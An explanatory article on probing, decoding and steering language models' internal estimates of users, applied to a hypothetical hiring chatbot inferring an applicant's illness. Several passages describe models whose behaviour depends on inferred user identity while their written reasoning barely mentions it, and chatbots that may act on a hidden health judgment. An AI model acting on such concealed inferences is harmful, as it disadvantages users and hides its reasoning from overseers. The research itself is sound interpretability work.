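# Detecting and Suppressing Health Attributes in Language Models' Internal Models of Their Users

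## What a user model is and which health attributes are at issue

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Good prediction depends partly on who is writing. For example, a child who asks about chest pain needs a different answer than a cardiologist does, and the wording of the question often hints at which of them is asking. A network trained on large amounts of human text learns to pick up these hints, so it forms estimates about its user, including some about things the user never mentioned.

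A single spelling can be hint enough. Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, use the question of what color a football is. The American spelling suggests an American, for whom the ball is brown. With "colour" in the question, the black-and-white ball of British football becomes the natural answer. The spelling is a cue, meaning anything in the text that suggests an attribute without stating it. In their scheme a prompt carries some content *s* and may also lead the model to infer a background *b*, and the reply *Y* can depend on both. The model personalizes implicitly if changing the background alone changes the distribution of replies:

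P(Y | do(B = b₀)) ≠ P(Y | do(B = b₁))

The "do" marks an intervention in which someone sets the background to a value while the content stays the same. In 2024 Jin and colleagues thought current methods could not find *b* inside a large network and change it there, so they rewrote each prompt in another style and compared the replies. Other researchers have tried to find and change *b* itself.

A user model is the set of estimates about the current user that a language model carries in its activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer while processing text. One line of research on user models began with an exchange recounted in *Inside the Black Box* (Weaver, 2025). In 2023, the computer scientist Fernanda Viégas asked ChatGPT in Portuguese what to wear to a fancy work event. ChatGPT recommended a suit and addressed her as a man. When she suggested a dress, it agreed and switched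 to addressing her as a woman. Viégas and her collaborator Martin Wattenberg wondered whether the network had an internal model of gender. The exchange could not settle the question, since a habit of defaulting to masculine forms would produce the same first reply, so answering it requires examining the activations.

### From text to activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta that many of these studies use, has 32 layers and passes 4,096 numbers per token from each layer to the next.

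Nearly all current chatbots use a design called the transformer, in which the layers share a common workspace. This is the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step at layer ℓ as follows, leaving out a rescaling operation:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

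Here h_(ℓ−1) is the stream as it enters the layer. Attn is the attention step, which brings in information from other token positions, and h′_ℓ is the stream after the attention output is added. MLP is a small network that works on each position separately. Since each layer only adds to the stream, the stream at any depth equals the token's starting numbers plus the outputs of all layers up to that point.

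Attention lets a user model build up over a conversation. A remark about lost years in one message and a remark about tiredness in another occupy different token positions, and a later position can draw on both. This also makes the model's estimates about the user harder to find. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces how Llama 3.1 8B arrives at a user's gender and notes that the model does not keep such inferences at any fixed position. Researchers have to choose a layer and a position to read, and a negative result may only mean that they chose the wrong ones.

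### Attributes as directions

The 4,096 numbers at one position define a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Much of the research assumes that an attribute corresponds to a direction in that space along which the attribute's estimated value varies. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to the observation in 2013 that the difference between a network's word vectors for "king" and "queen" roughly equals the difference between those for "man" and "woman".

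*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) gives a small example of a network with two numbers per position, so its vectors can be drawn on squared paper. The concept "dogs" is the arrow [2.0, −0.3], which points right and slightly down, and "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], which points mostly up. The phrase "dogs jump" is their sum, [2.6, 1.5]. We can measure how much "jump" a vector contains by multiplying its numbers by the matching numbers in the "jump" arrow and adding the results. The phrase scores 4.26 and "dogs" alone scores 0.66, a gap that makes "jump" easy to detect. "Dogs" scores above zero because the two arrows are not quite perpendicular, and for the same reason an edit along one arrow slightly changes the score for the other concept.

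Applied to "has a chronic illness" instead of "jump", the linear picture gives the hypothesis that a model represents this health attribute as a direction. That hypothesis is tentative. Barez and colleagues call the linear picture a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Some concepts have a different shape, such as the days of the week, which models can arrange in a circle. Even where a direction exists, it may be only one of several structures that carry the same concept, so finding it does not mean finding them all.

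Lee and colleagues warn that finding a direction for one attribute does not show that another attribute has one, and that evidence from one model does not carry over to the next. The same label can also cover different things. One study of "gender" turned masculine nouns into feminine ones, while another looked at bias in sentences about nurses. The choice of label can decide the result, as it did in research on a small network that had learned the board game Othello. Researchers used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict an attribute from activations. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, while probes for "my stone" versus "your stone" reached 99 percent. The activations did encode the board, but under a description the researchers had not tried at first. A search for "disabled" could go wrong in the same way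 if a network represents something closer to "needs a different schedule".

### A job applicant and a hiring chatbot

Suppose a company uses a chatbot for first interviews, before it has made anyone an offer. The chatbot asks applicants about their experience and availability, then writes a summary for a recruiter. One applicant explains that they were out of work for two years, still get tired easily, and would need flexible mornings. The applicant doesn't mention a diagnosis, and the chatbot doesn't ask for one.

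The applicant has disclosed a health symptom, fatigue, but not its cause. Together with the gap and the mornings, the fatigue could suggest chronic illness, depression or the after-effects of cancer treatment, but also a small child who wakes at night. This example doesn't specify whether the applicant has a medical condition, because a model can form the estimate either way.

### Four places where information about a user can sit

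People who worry about what a chatbot "knows" may mean any of four things, and only the one in the last row of the table is part of the user model.

| Kind of information | In the hiring example | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored profile or chat memory | A file from an earlier session notes that the applicant "was unwell last year" | The stored file |
| Fact in the current conversation | The applicant writes that they get tired easily | The transcript |
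| Inference the model states | The summary for the recruiter mentions "a possible health condition" | The model's output, including any written reasoning |
| Inference that exists only in activations | The residual stream has a high value along a direction for chronic illness, and no text mentions illness | Inside the network, with access to its activations |

Stored memory is ordinary text that software adds to the model's context. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has a memory system that accumulates facts about the user. The version that Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues examined in *user awareness in frontier models* also put the account's e-mail address into the context. A user or a company can read and delete such text, but once it reaches the model, the model can draw further inferences from it, as it can from anything else in the conversation.

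Stated and unstated inferences are harder to separate. Zhong and colleagues gave Claude models the names, e-mail addresses and occupations of 280 people, real and invented, and set them tasks to which the user's identity was not directly relevant. The models' behavior shifted for well-known AI researchers, by small amounts on average. Another model checked the reasoning traces and found an explicit mention of the user's identity in 118 of 14,066 trials, or 0.84 percent. For some of these models only summaries of the reasoning were available, so the true rate may be higher. The results also concern famous names, and the team did not measure activations. Still, they show that behavior can depend on who the user appears to be while the written reasoning hardly mentions it. Nothing about this pattern is specific to researchers, but the study did not test whether it holds for illness.

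Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* that stopping a model from voicing a judgment does not necessarily stop the judgment from shaping its reply, and may make the judgment harder to inspect. For example, a hiring company could forbid its chatbot to mention health and get summaries that never do, while an applicant's supposed illness still affected the recommendation.

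Questioning the model also doesn't settle what it had inferred earlier. Arora and colleagues elicited gender inferences by having users describe a habit, such as lifting weights at the gym, and then ask for a Wikipedia-style fact box about themselves with a field for gender. Because the model has to fill in the field, the result shows what it will say when it must give an answer, which may differ from whatever influenced an ordinary reply.

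### What counts as a health attribute

A health attribute is a fact about a person's physical or mental condition, such as a disability, diagnosis, symptom or pregnancy. Few studies of user models examine health attributes directly, and most of the evidence concerns age, gender, education and income. Holmov and colleagues worked with 13 attributes, including gender, continent, income, political orientation and whether the user means harm. None is a health condition. The closest is perceived emotional state, with values such as "stressed" and "sad", but writing a sad message is very different from having a diagnosis of depression. There are several reasons why findings about these other attributes might not apply to health.

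Many conditions are rare, which changes what a given accuracy is worth. Take a classifier that is right 90 percent of the time about people who have an attribute and 90 percent of the time about people who do not. If half of 1,000 applicants are women, it labels 500 people as women and is right about 450 of them. If 10 of the 1,000 have a certain illness, it correctly flags 9 of those and wrongly flags 99 of the healthy ones, so that 11 out of 12 flags are mistaken. A classifier that always answers "healthy" would meanwhile score 99 percent. (The figures are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any rare condition.)

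Health also leaves fewer marks on language than gender does. In Portuguese, the form of an adjective can reveal a speaker's gender, and English has gendered pronouns and titles, but no language marks diabetes in its grammar. Unless users disclose a condition, the model has only indirect cues, such as a career gap, a request about mornings, or a passing mention of appointments. Each cue has many explanations unrelated to health, so the model has to base its estimate on a combination of them. Two applicants with the same illness may well share no cues.

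Health conditions also change. A pregnancy ends, a depression lifts and returns, and a two-year gap may reflect an illness that is over. Research on user models has mostly treated attributes as fixed for the length of a conversation. An exception in related work is *Evaluation of LLMs-based Hidden States as Author Representations*, in which Soni, Chitale and colleagues used language models' internal states to predict writers' psychological outcomes, treating these partly as changing over time.

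"Health" is a legal and administrative category as much as a natural one. Deafness, epilepsy and post-traumatic stress disorder can all count as disabilities, but people write about them in very different ways. A network could therefore represent each condition without having a direction for disability in general.

Holmov and colleagues point out that whom the model takes the user to be is a separate question from who the user is. The hiring chatbot's network could easily represent an applicant as chronically ill when they are just a tired parent. The estimate would be wrong, but it would still be part of the user model, and the applicant can lose the job because of it.

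### Three questions about the applicant

The applicant's own words are in the transcript, so a classifier that only detects the word "tired" does not show that the model has a hidden estimate of illness. A convincing measurement has to find information about illness in the activations beyond what simple features of the text provide.

The question of suppression is whether anyone can intervene to stop the estimated condition from influencing the output. The chatbot should still note that the applicant asked for flexible mornings, because the employer needs to know that, but the supposed illness should not affect the rest of the summary.

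The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) limits what employers may ask about applicants' health and when they may ask it. Congress wrote it with people and forms that ask questions in mind. The hiring chatbot asked about experience and availability, but it still estimated whether the applicant had an illness.

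## Reading user attributes with linear probes

Viégas and Wattenberg's question about ChatGPT's masculine Portuguese led to the method that much later work on user models has followed. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-2-Chat 13B, an open chatbot from Meta. The probes predicted the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, which the team chose because they matter in decisions such as hiring, lending and college admission. The team did not test the method on health attributes such as illness or disability.

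### From role-played conversations to a probe

A probe learns from examples with known answers. The team found no suitable collection of real conversations labeled with users' attributes, so it had two language models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat itself, write conversations in which one side played a user with a given attribute. The instruction for a male user included the sentence "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender." The models produced 13,900 conversations, averaging 7.5 turns each.

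As a check, the team had a stronger model, GPT-4, classify each attribute from the text. Its labels matched the intended ones in 88 percent of the conversations for age, 93 percent for gender and 95 percent for socioeconomic status. It could not determine a user's education unless the user stated it. The team also dropped a third gender category, non-binary, partly because the generated conversations and the resulting classifiers conflated it with sexual orientation. A model role-playing "a person with depression" could make a similar error, for example by writing about grief or unemployment.

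To read an attribute, the researchers append a sentence in the chatbot's own voice to the end of the conversation: "I think the {attribute} of this user is", with "age" or "gender" in the slot. At the last token of that sentence the network is about to predict the missing word. The researchers record the residual stream there and feed it to the probe:

p = σ(⟨x, θ⟩)

Here x is the vector of 5,120 numbers that Llama-2-Chat 13B has at that position, and θ is an equally long list of weights. The brackets mean the same multiply-and-add score we used to measure how much "jump" a phrase contains. The sum is called a logit. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the logit to a value between 0 and 1, so a logit of 0 gives 0.5 and a logit of 2.75 gives 0.94.

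Training adjusts θ, with a penalty on large weights, so that p is near 1 for, say, adolescent users and near 0 for users of other ages. Each category has its own probe at each layer. The team trained the probes on 80 percent of the conversations and tested them on the other 20 percent. At the best layer, accuracy ranged from 0.94 for gender to 0.98 for age.

Chen and colleagues noticed that accuracy generally rose with depth, which suggested to them that the probes were not simply picking up information from the raw text. But some rise would occur even if attention carried over only the presence of telltale words from the conversation. The appended sentence ends with the same word in every conversation, so the vector entering the first layer at that position is the same for all users, and a probe there could do no better than guessing. Attention then brings in information from the conversation,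 layer by layer.

### Changing the estimate and comparing the answers

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test whether the information affects behavior, the team trained another set of probes on the last token of the user's last message, without the appended sentence. The team called these control probes, because they are used to control the chatbot, and called the original ones reading probes. The network is preparing its reply at the end of the user's message, so the activations there should contain whatever it needs to answer this particular user.

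The intervention adds a multiple of the probe's weight vector v to the activations:

x ← x + N·v

The team used a strength of N = 8 in the 20th through 29th layers and repeated the addition until the reply was complete. For each attribute, it wrote 30 questions whose answers could depend on that attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The chatbot answered each question under two opposite settings, such as "female" and "male", and GPT-4 then had to match the replies to the settings, which guessing would get right about half the time.

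| Attribute | Conversations | Accuracy, reading probe | Accuracy, control probe | Intervention success, reading probe | Intervention success, control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (4 categories) | 4,000 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Gender (2) | 2,400 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Education (3) | 4,500 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Socioeconomic status (3) | 3,000 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

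For every attribute, the control probes succeeded on more questions than the reading probes, although the reading probes predicted the attribute more accurately. For gender, the control probes succeeded on 28 of 30 questions and the reading probes on 24. The team hypothesizes that the control probes worked better because they were trained on many different user requests, whereas the reading probes were trained on a single artificial task.

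Some edits changed the chatbot's factual claims. When a user asked about transportation to Hawaii, the unedited chatbot suggested direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set its internal representation of the user's socioeconomic status to low, it answered that no direct flights were available.

The team then put the probes into a dashboard beside the chat window. It showed the top category for each attribute with a confidence level, and users could override the category. Nineteen people, 16 of them students or researchers, asked the chatbot for help with a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They valued seeing the estimates, which helped them notice biased replies. All of them had used chatbots before, and most had a background in science or technology, so other users might react differently.

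In a follow-up, *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied several open chatbots and 120 user requests, measuring how a user's attributes change the activations and how changing the activations alters the reply. In every model they tested, editing the activations had the same effects on replies as giving the chatbot the information in the conversation. As they gradually raised a chatbot's estimate of the user's socioeconomic status, the prices of the items it suggested also changed gradually. Probes trained on synthetic conversations predicted the self-reported gender of real Reddit commenters with 89.5 percent accuracy. The researchers call the analysis "delicate" because it depends on subtle cues mixed with confounding variables.

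### How much the words alone give away

If a language model writes a conversation to reflect the user's gender, the wording will contain clues to the label, and a much simpler program may be able to find them. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested this on the conversations that the 2024 team released. A linear classifier predicted the attribute without using a language model, based on how often each n-gram occurred. The n-grams were single words, pairs of adjacent words, and strings of two to four characters.

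| Attribute | Always guessing the largest category | N-gram classifier (95% interval) | Reading probe | N-gram classifier trained on GPT-3.5 text, tested on Llama-2-Chat text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | no data |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.90 |

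Every reading probe scores within the n-gram classifier's interval, and every control probe scores below the classifier. Using only the user's turns gives nearly the same results, so the clues are in what the role-played user writes. Some of these clues have little to do with users. As the last column shows, a classifier trained on GPT-3.5's conversations did worse on Llama-2-Chat's, so it had partly learned GPT-3.5's writing habits. This may also explain why n-grams predict education with 97 percent accuracy even though GPT-4 could not determine it from the text.

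Garg proposes reading every probe score against two reference points. The floor is the accuracy that simple features of the input reach without the model's activations. The ceiling is the accuracy that all the information in the input would allow. A network computes its activations from the text, so they cannot contain more information about the user than the text does. What the network can add is knowledge from its training, such as which first names are usually women's, and a classifier that only counts n-grams has to learn such things from the probe's own training examples. The gap between floor and ceiling is the headroom, and the normalized score U is the share of it that a probe recovers:

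U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The true ceiling for these conversations is unknown, so Garg sets it to 1. The rounded scores give (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.25 for gender and (0.98 − 0.98) / (1 − 0.98) = 0 for age. Garg's values, calculated from unrounded scores, are 0.27 for gender and 0.11 for age.

When the headroom is small, slight changes in the scores can change U substantially. The test set for age has 800 conversations, so a headroom of 0.02 is only 16 conversations, and classifying two more correctly would raise U by more than 0.1. For gender, moving the floor from one end of its interval to the other lowers U from 0.45 to 0. Garg therefore prefers to compare the raw scores here, and concludes that they can neither establish nor rule out a user model. Even if a network represents gender well, that representation can raise the score very little above the floor in these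 conversations.

The same comparison can support a probe when the floor is lower. For the Othello network, Garg computed a floor from who had placed each stone, ignoring later flips. For black versus white stones, the floor was 0.80, above the linear probe's 0.74. For "my stone" versus "your stone", the floor was 0.81 and the linear probe reached 0.99, so the activations do contain information about the flips when stones are labeled this way.

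The Reddit result needs its own baseline. An n-gram classifier trained on the role-played conversations and tested on predicting the Reddit commenters' gender would show how much of the 89.5 percent comes from vocabulary that men and women use differently in both datasets.

### What the interventions still support

The replies in the intervention differed because the team had added a vector to the activations, so the probes must have found directions that affect what the chatbot writes. Word counts cannot explain this result, because an n-gram classifier can only sort replies that have already been written.

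It is less clear what these directions represent. One might represent the estimate that the user is a woman, or feminine topics and style in general, and in either case GPT-4 could match the edited replies to the right setting. Adding a direction at strength 8 in ten layers may also push the activations outside the range that ordinary conversations produce. GPT-4 compared two opposite edits, so the success rates do not measure how much the chatbot's unedited estimate of a real user affects its replies. The 2025 follow-up provides better evidence by comparing edits with information in the conversation itself, but the word "woman" in a conversation can change the topic as well as the user model.

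One way around the problem of the floor is to train probes on plain statements and test them on cues. For *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) wrote 2,500 messages in which users state their gender, race and class. Each message also mentions someone with different attributes, as in "I'm poor, my neighbor is rich", so that the probe has to learn whose attribute it is predicting. Another 500 messages disclose nothing. They then gave four open models messages that contained only a name or an occupation. In Magistral 24B, a randomly chosen woman's first name scored as more female than a randomly chosen man's 98.9 percent of the time. In the three larger models, the gender scores for 50 occupations correlated with the actual share of women in them at 0.79 to 0.87.

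A probe trained only on statements like "I'm a woman" has learned almost nothing about "Connor" or "nanny" from its training data, so it should score near chance on them unless the network already associates these words with gender. The probes' success must therefore come mostly from the network's existing associations. This is better evidence than a high score on role-played conversations. However, the tests with names and occupations used only first-person messages, with no comparison such as "my neighbor is a nanny", so the probe may be responding to a feminine word wherever it occurs.

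### Which cues move a probe

An experiment from August 2026 instead changed one feature of a message at a time. It used Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, with 2024-style probes for age, gender, education, socioeconomic status and mood. The experimenter started from 48 neutral messages about topics such as cooking, travel and tech support, made 520 pairs that each differed by a single edit, and measured the change in each probe's logit.

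A single emoji changed the gender logit by 0.62 on average, compared with 0.035 for random edits. By this measure, emoji affected the gender probe more than any other kind of edit, including an explicit statement about the user. In 15 percent of the relevant messages, one emoji flipped the prediction, always from male to female. Moving the emoji from the end of the message to the middle preserved 89 percent of the effect. More complex grammar raised the estimate of education, while typos and missing punctuation tended to lower it. Luxury terms such as "five-star" flipped the prediction of socioeconomic status in 6 of 10 pairs, while budget terms such as "cheapest" flipped it in 1 of 16.

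Switching from American to British spelling had almost no effect on any of the five probes, but in Jin and colleagues' football example the same kind of change determines the color of the ball. The two results are compatible because none of the five probes was for nationality. A set of probes covers only the attributes that someone thought to include, so a dashboard that shows age and gender could miss an illness the model attributes to an applicant.

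The gender probe had a strong male default, giving a probability of 0.94 that the user was male for a neutral message. "As a dad of three" raised this to 0.996, and "As a mum of three" lowered it only to 0.50. In logits, the neutral message scores 2.75, the dad 5.5 and the mum 0, so the two phrases move the probe's output equally far in opposite directions from a starting point on the male side. The 0.50 therefore doesn't mean that the network represents the mother as a man half the time. The default may come from the probe rather than the network. The probe was trained only on conversations written to reveal that the user was a woman or a man, so it has no separate output for a lack of evidence, and its output for a neutral message depends on where training happened to place the boundary.

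The experimenter repeated the test on three other models, whose patterns of sensitivity correlated with the original model's at 0.88 to 0.92. The models may agree because they learned the same associations from similar text. They would also agree if their probes were trained on similar role-played conversations in which the women used more emoji. An n-gram classifier trained on such conversations would react to emoji too. The experiment therefore identifies what the probes respond to but does not answer Garg's objection.

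Mood is the closest of the five attributes to health, and its probe was the least specific to the user. The probe only partly distinguished the user's own emotion from the conversation's emotional tone. A probe for depression could have the same weakness and flag an applicant who only describes a sad film.

### What a health probe would need

Suppose researchers want to know whether the hiring chatbot's network represents the tired applicant as chronically ill. They could use the 2024 method and have a language model play ill and healthy applicants. The probe would probably score above 0.9, but so would an n-gram classifier, because a model told to play an ill applicant will write about being ill.

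At a minimum, then, a probe should be compared with a text classifier trained on the same text. The comparison is more informative when the training and test sets use different cues. Garg compared published probes, trained to detect true statements using comparisons of numbers, with an n-gram classifier trained on the same comparisons. On Spanish–English translations, the probes scored 0.97 and the classifier scored 0.49, which is chance level. A similar test for health would train on users who write "I have diabetes" and test on users who mention taking metformin, a common diabetes drug. Word counts from the training text would not link the two, but a network trained on medical text could have learned the link. Researchers can also train one classifier on the n-grams and activations together and measure how much the activations improve its predictions.

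Control tasks deal with a different problem, which is that a flexible probe may learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang introduced them in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) for probes that predict grammatical properties. Every word type gets a random label, so the only way to do well is to memorize. Barez and colleagues give the resulting measure, called selectivity:

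selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy, which is one reason to keep health probes linear. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues object in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that the control tasks used to measure selectivity hardly resemble language. The English word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label, so the best solution is to memorize each word's label.

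If researchers assign "ill" and "healthy" to conversations at random, neither the words nor the activations predict the labels, so a probe that merely picks up the vocabulary of role-played patients would look highly selective. To expose such a shortcut, the control has to keep it and break only the labels' link to the attribute. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether a model will succeed from a given point in its reasoning. Such a probe could score well just by recognizing the position, because success is more common at some positions. The researchers shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which left each position's success rate intact. The real probes still outscored the controls, by 0.284 on average in Llama 3.1 8B on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. In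 the hiring case, one could shuffle the health labels among applicants who all mention a career gap. A probe that had only learned to detect the gap would do no better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

The conversations should include other people's illnesses, following Bouchaud and Ramaciotti. People often write to a chatbot about a sick parent or child, and an applicant may explain a two-year gap by saying that they cared for one. If the illness score is as high for caregivers as for patients, the probe is detecting illness as a topic rather than revealing the user model.

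The probe also needs a category for "no information", separate from "healthy", because most people who don't mention an illness don't say they are well either. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, trained probes with such a category for age, gender, race and socioeconomic status. Their users introduced themselves with fixed templates that either stated the attribute or revealed nothing, because role-played conversations like those from 2024 make it impossible to isolate the effect of stereotypes. Later messages mentioned foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Gemma 2 9B's race probe predicted "Asian" 7.4 percent of the time in conversations without stereotypes and 98.8 percent of the time in those with stereotypically Asian items. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate rose from zero to 24.6 percent. When users directly asked what their attributes were, none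 of the models named the stereotyped group in more than 2 percent of answers.

Even with the extra category, the age probes for Llama and Gemma drifted toward "child" in conversations without stereotypes. A health probe would need the same check on long, uneventful conversations to see whether it starts to predict an illness that nothing in the text suggests.

Finally, the probe has to work on real users who aren't playing a role. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, used two collections of real conversations whose participants had reported their own demographics. They put all of each participant's conversations in either the training data or the test data, so that a probe could not score better by recognizing someone's style. The probes generally beat simple baselines in some of the later layers, but their scores were low. In Gemma 3 12B,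 on the larger collection of 26,521 conversations, F1 scores were mostly below 0.3. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. The topic of a conversation predicted the models' advice much better than the user's demographics did. Relying on topic is an even greater risk when probing for health. A question about insulin may come from a patient, a nurse or a student, so the test data should include all three.

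Even a probe that passes these tests was trained on labels that describe the users rather than the network's representation of them. If the hiring chatbot's network wrongly represents a tired parent as chronically ill, a probe that detects this representation is marked wrong because the parent's label is "healthy".

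## Decoders trained on the model's own beliefs about the user

Researchers can avoid this problem by changing the labels, so that a probe learns to predict what the model estimates about the user instead of who the user is. If the model takes the tired parent to be ill, the correct label is now "chronically ill". Researchers often call such an estimate a belief, whether it is true or false. Here the word means an estimate in the user model that shapes what the model writes, and it need not imply that a language model has a mind.

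When a model wrongly infers that an applicant is ill, whether anyone notices can depend on the labels used to train the illness detector. Training the detector to match applicants' medical records would teach it to miss the model's mistakes. If an applicant has an illness that the model has not inferred, the label "ill" also trains the detector to use hints in the text that the model itself does not use.

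A survey can record a person's gender, but researchers have to infer a network's estimate of it from behavior. The essay *do llms have beliefs* discusses when such an inference is justified, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that an entity has beliefs if we can predict its behavior well by treating it as an at least somewhat rational agent. If an agent's response in one situation doesn't help us predict its response in another, we can't describe it as having beliefs. By this standard, a single summary that mentions illness is weak evidence that the chatbot believes the applicant is ill. The chatbot would have to treat the applicant as ill across many different requests.

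### Revealed beliefs

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, turned this idea into a procedure at the research organization Transluce. They take a conversation x and add a follow-up request z whose answer depends on the attribute. For example, if a user asks where to renew a driver's license and the model M names an office in Tokyo, the answer reveals an estimate of where the user lives. The team collects replies to one or more such requests:

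y_i = M([x; z_i])

Another language model reads each reply and assigns a probability to every possible value of the attribute. The revealed belief is the average of these probabilities across the replies.

A method for reading the user model has to pass two tests. Its output should match the revealed belief, and changing the activations to change that output should also change the language model's behavior. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a method could pass both tests without finding the language model's "true" representation, which may not even be well defined.

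The second test is needed because a network can encode an attribute but make little use of it. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* reports that linear probes could separate four age groups in the activations of Llama 3.2 3B, but the model was poor at acknowledging the user's age or acting on it. If a probe could detect an applicant's illness but the illness never affected the summary, the applicant would not be harmed.

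### A second model that answers questions about the first

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) introduced LatentQA, the task of answering open-ended questions about a model's activations in ordinary language. They fine-tuned a second language model, the decoder, on activations paired with questions and answers. A linear probe needs training examples for each attribute it detects, but because the decoder can already process language, a researcher can ask it about attributes missing from its fine-tuning data.

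Choi and colleagues built a decoder for user models. They defined 80 attributes and had language models write pairs of texts for each. The first text is a system prompt, an instruction that comes before the conversation, that reveals something about the user, such as that they exercise a few times a month. The second is a user message whose answer depends on that fact, such as a question about how many calories to eat per day. The team kept a pair only if the reply revealed the intended value and the system prompt made that value more probable than it was without a system prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, 78,964 of 399,232 pairs passed, about one in five.

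The researchers then recorded Llama's activations at the tokens of the user message only. The question about calories doesn't say how often the user exercises, so any trace of this in those activations must have arrived through attention to the system prompt. The decoder starts as a copy of Llama. Its input is a row of question marks followed by a question about the user, and the team replaces the activations at the question marks with the recorded ones. Training adjusts a small set of added weights to make the correct answer r more probable, given the question q and the activations h:

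maximize the average of log p_decoder(r | q, h)

To test the decoder on real people, the team used PRISM, a collection of conversations whose participants had also filled in a survey. To get Llama's revealed belief about each user's gender, the team separately added two requests to each conversation, one for a Wikipedia-style fact box about the user and one for the user's obituary. It kept the conversations in which both replies implied the same gender, even if that differed from the survey answer.

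The decoder's answer matched the participant's self-reported gender in 61 percent of cases, compared with 56 percent when the researchers asked Llama directly. It matched Llama's revealed belief in 73 percent, so it follows the model's estimate more closely than the participant's self-report, as intended. It also predicted the revealed belief better than a linear probe trained on self-reported gender. That comparison is not quite even, because the probe was trained on a different target and received only five token positions, while the decoder received the whole last message. The probe did have one advantage, since, unlike the decoder, it had been trained on PRISM conversations.

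With the larger Llama 3.1 70B, the decoder matched self-reported gender in 47 percent of cases, about as often as randomly guessing "male" or "female" would. Asking the model directly did worse, at 26 percent for open questions and 6 percent for multiple choice. Choi and colleagues suggest that direct questions may become less reliable as models become more capable.

None of the attributes in these evaluations is a health condition, so the results don't show whether such a decoder can detect an illness the model has inferred. The training filter also keeps only pairs in which the model's estimate agrees with the system prompt, so the decoder never trains on a mistaken estimate. PRISM tests cases where the estimate and the facts differ, but its revealed beliefs cover only gender.

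Editing a model's activations can change a decoder's prediction but leave the model's behavior mostly as it was. In the steering experiments, the team adjusted Llama's activations until the decoder's prediction changed, for example from "female" to "male", and then checked whether Llama's own output had changed too. One version of the decoder read a single middle layer and another read all layers. They were about equally good at reading attributes, but edits made through the single-layer version had much less effect on Llama's behavior. If a company edited its chatbot's activations until a decoder predicted "healthy", the chatbot might therefore still treat the applicant as ill in its summaries.

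### Checking a decoder against concepts and neurons

Because a decoder is itself a large language model, its answers are hard to check. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, make it answer from a short list of concepts. An encoder scores 32,768 learned directions at each token, keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero:

a′ = W_emb · TopK(W_enc · a + b_enc)

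Here a is the original activation vector, W_enc and b_enc produce the scores, and W_emb turns the 16 remaining scores back into a vector for the decoder. The encoder does not receive the question, so it has to pick concepts useful for many questions. The team first trained the system to predict the next words of web pages, then trained the decoder on 78 of the 80 user attributes, holding out gender and age. On those two, the system did about as well as a LatentQA decoder that receives the full activations.

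In one test message, a user reports brain fog and trouble concentrating and asks what might help. The system prompt says that the user is a woman, and the decoder is asked about gender. The active concepts include one for words such as "her", "girl" and "she". An auditor could search the same list for concepts related to illness, but might not recognize them. For a message from a male user, Huang and colleagues list the names "Jeff" and "Luis" as the relevant concepts, and the signs that a model thinks someone is ill might be equally indirect. A concept for illness would also be expected in a message about brain fog, and would not show who was ill.

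Arora and colleagues work with individual neurons, the units inside a layer's MLP. They trace backward from the gender that Llama 3.1 8B writes in the fact box to the neurons that contributed to it. A neuron's score is its activation multiplied by the output's sensitivity to that neuron, computed in a simplified version of the network. One neuron in a late layer scored higher on "male" examples than on the others in essentially every comparison. The best neuron for "female" scored higher on "female" examples in 90 percent of comparisons, where chance is 50 percent. A neuron in the first layer that responds to the word "gender" also contributed, but that word is the name of the field, so this neuron reflects the researchers' question rather than anything about the user.

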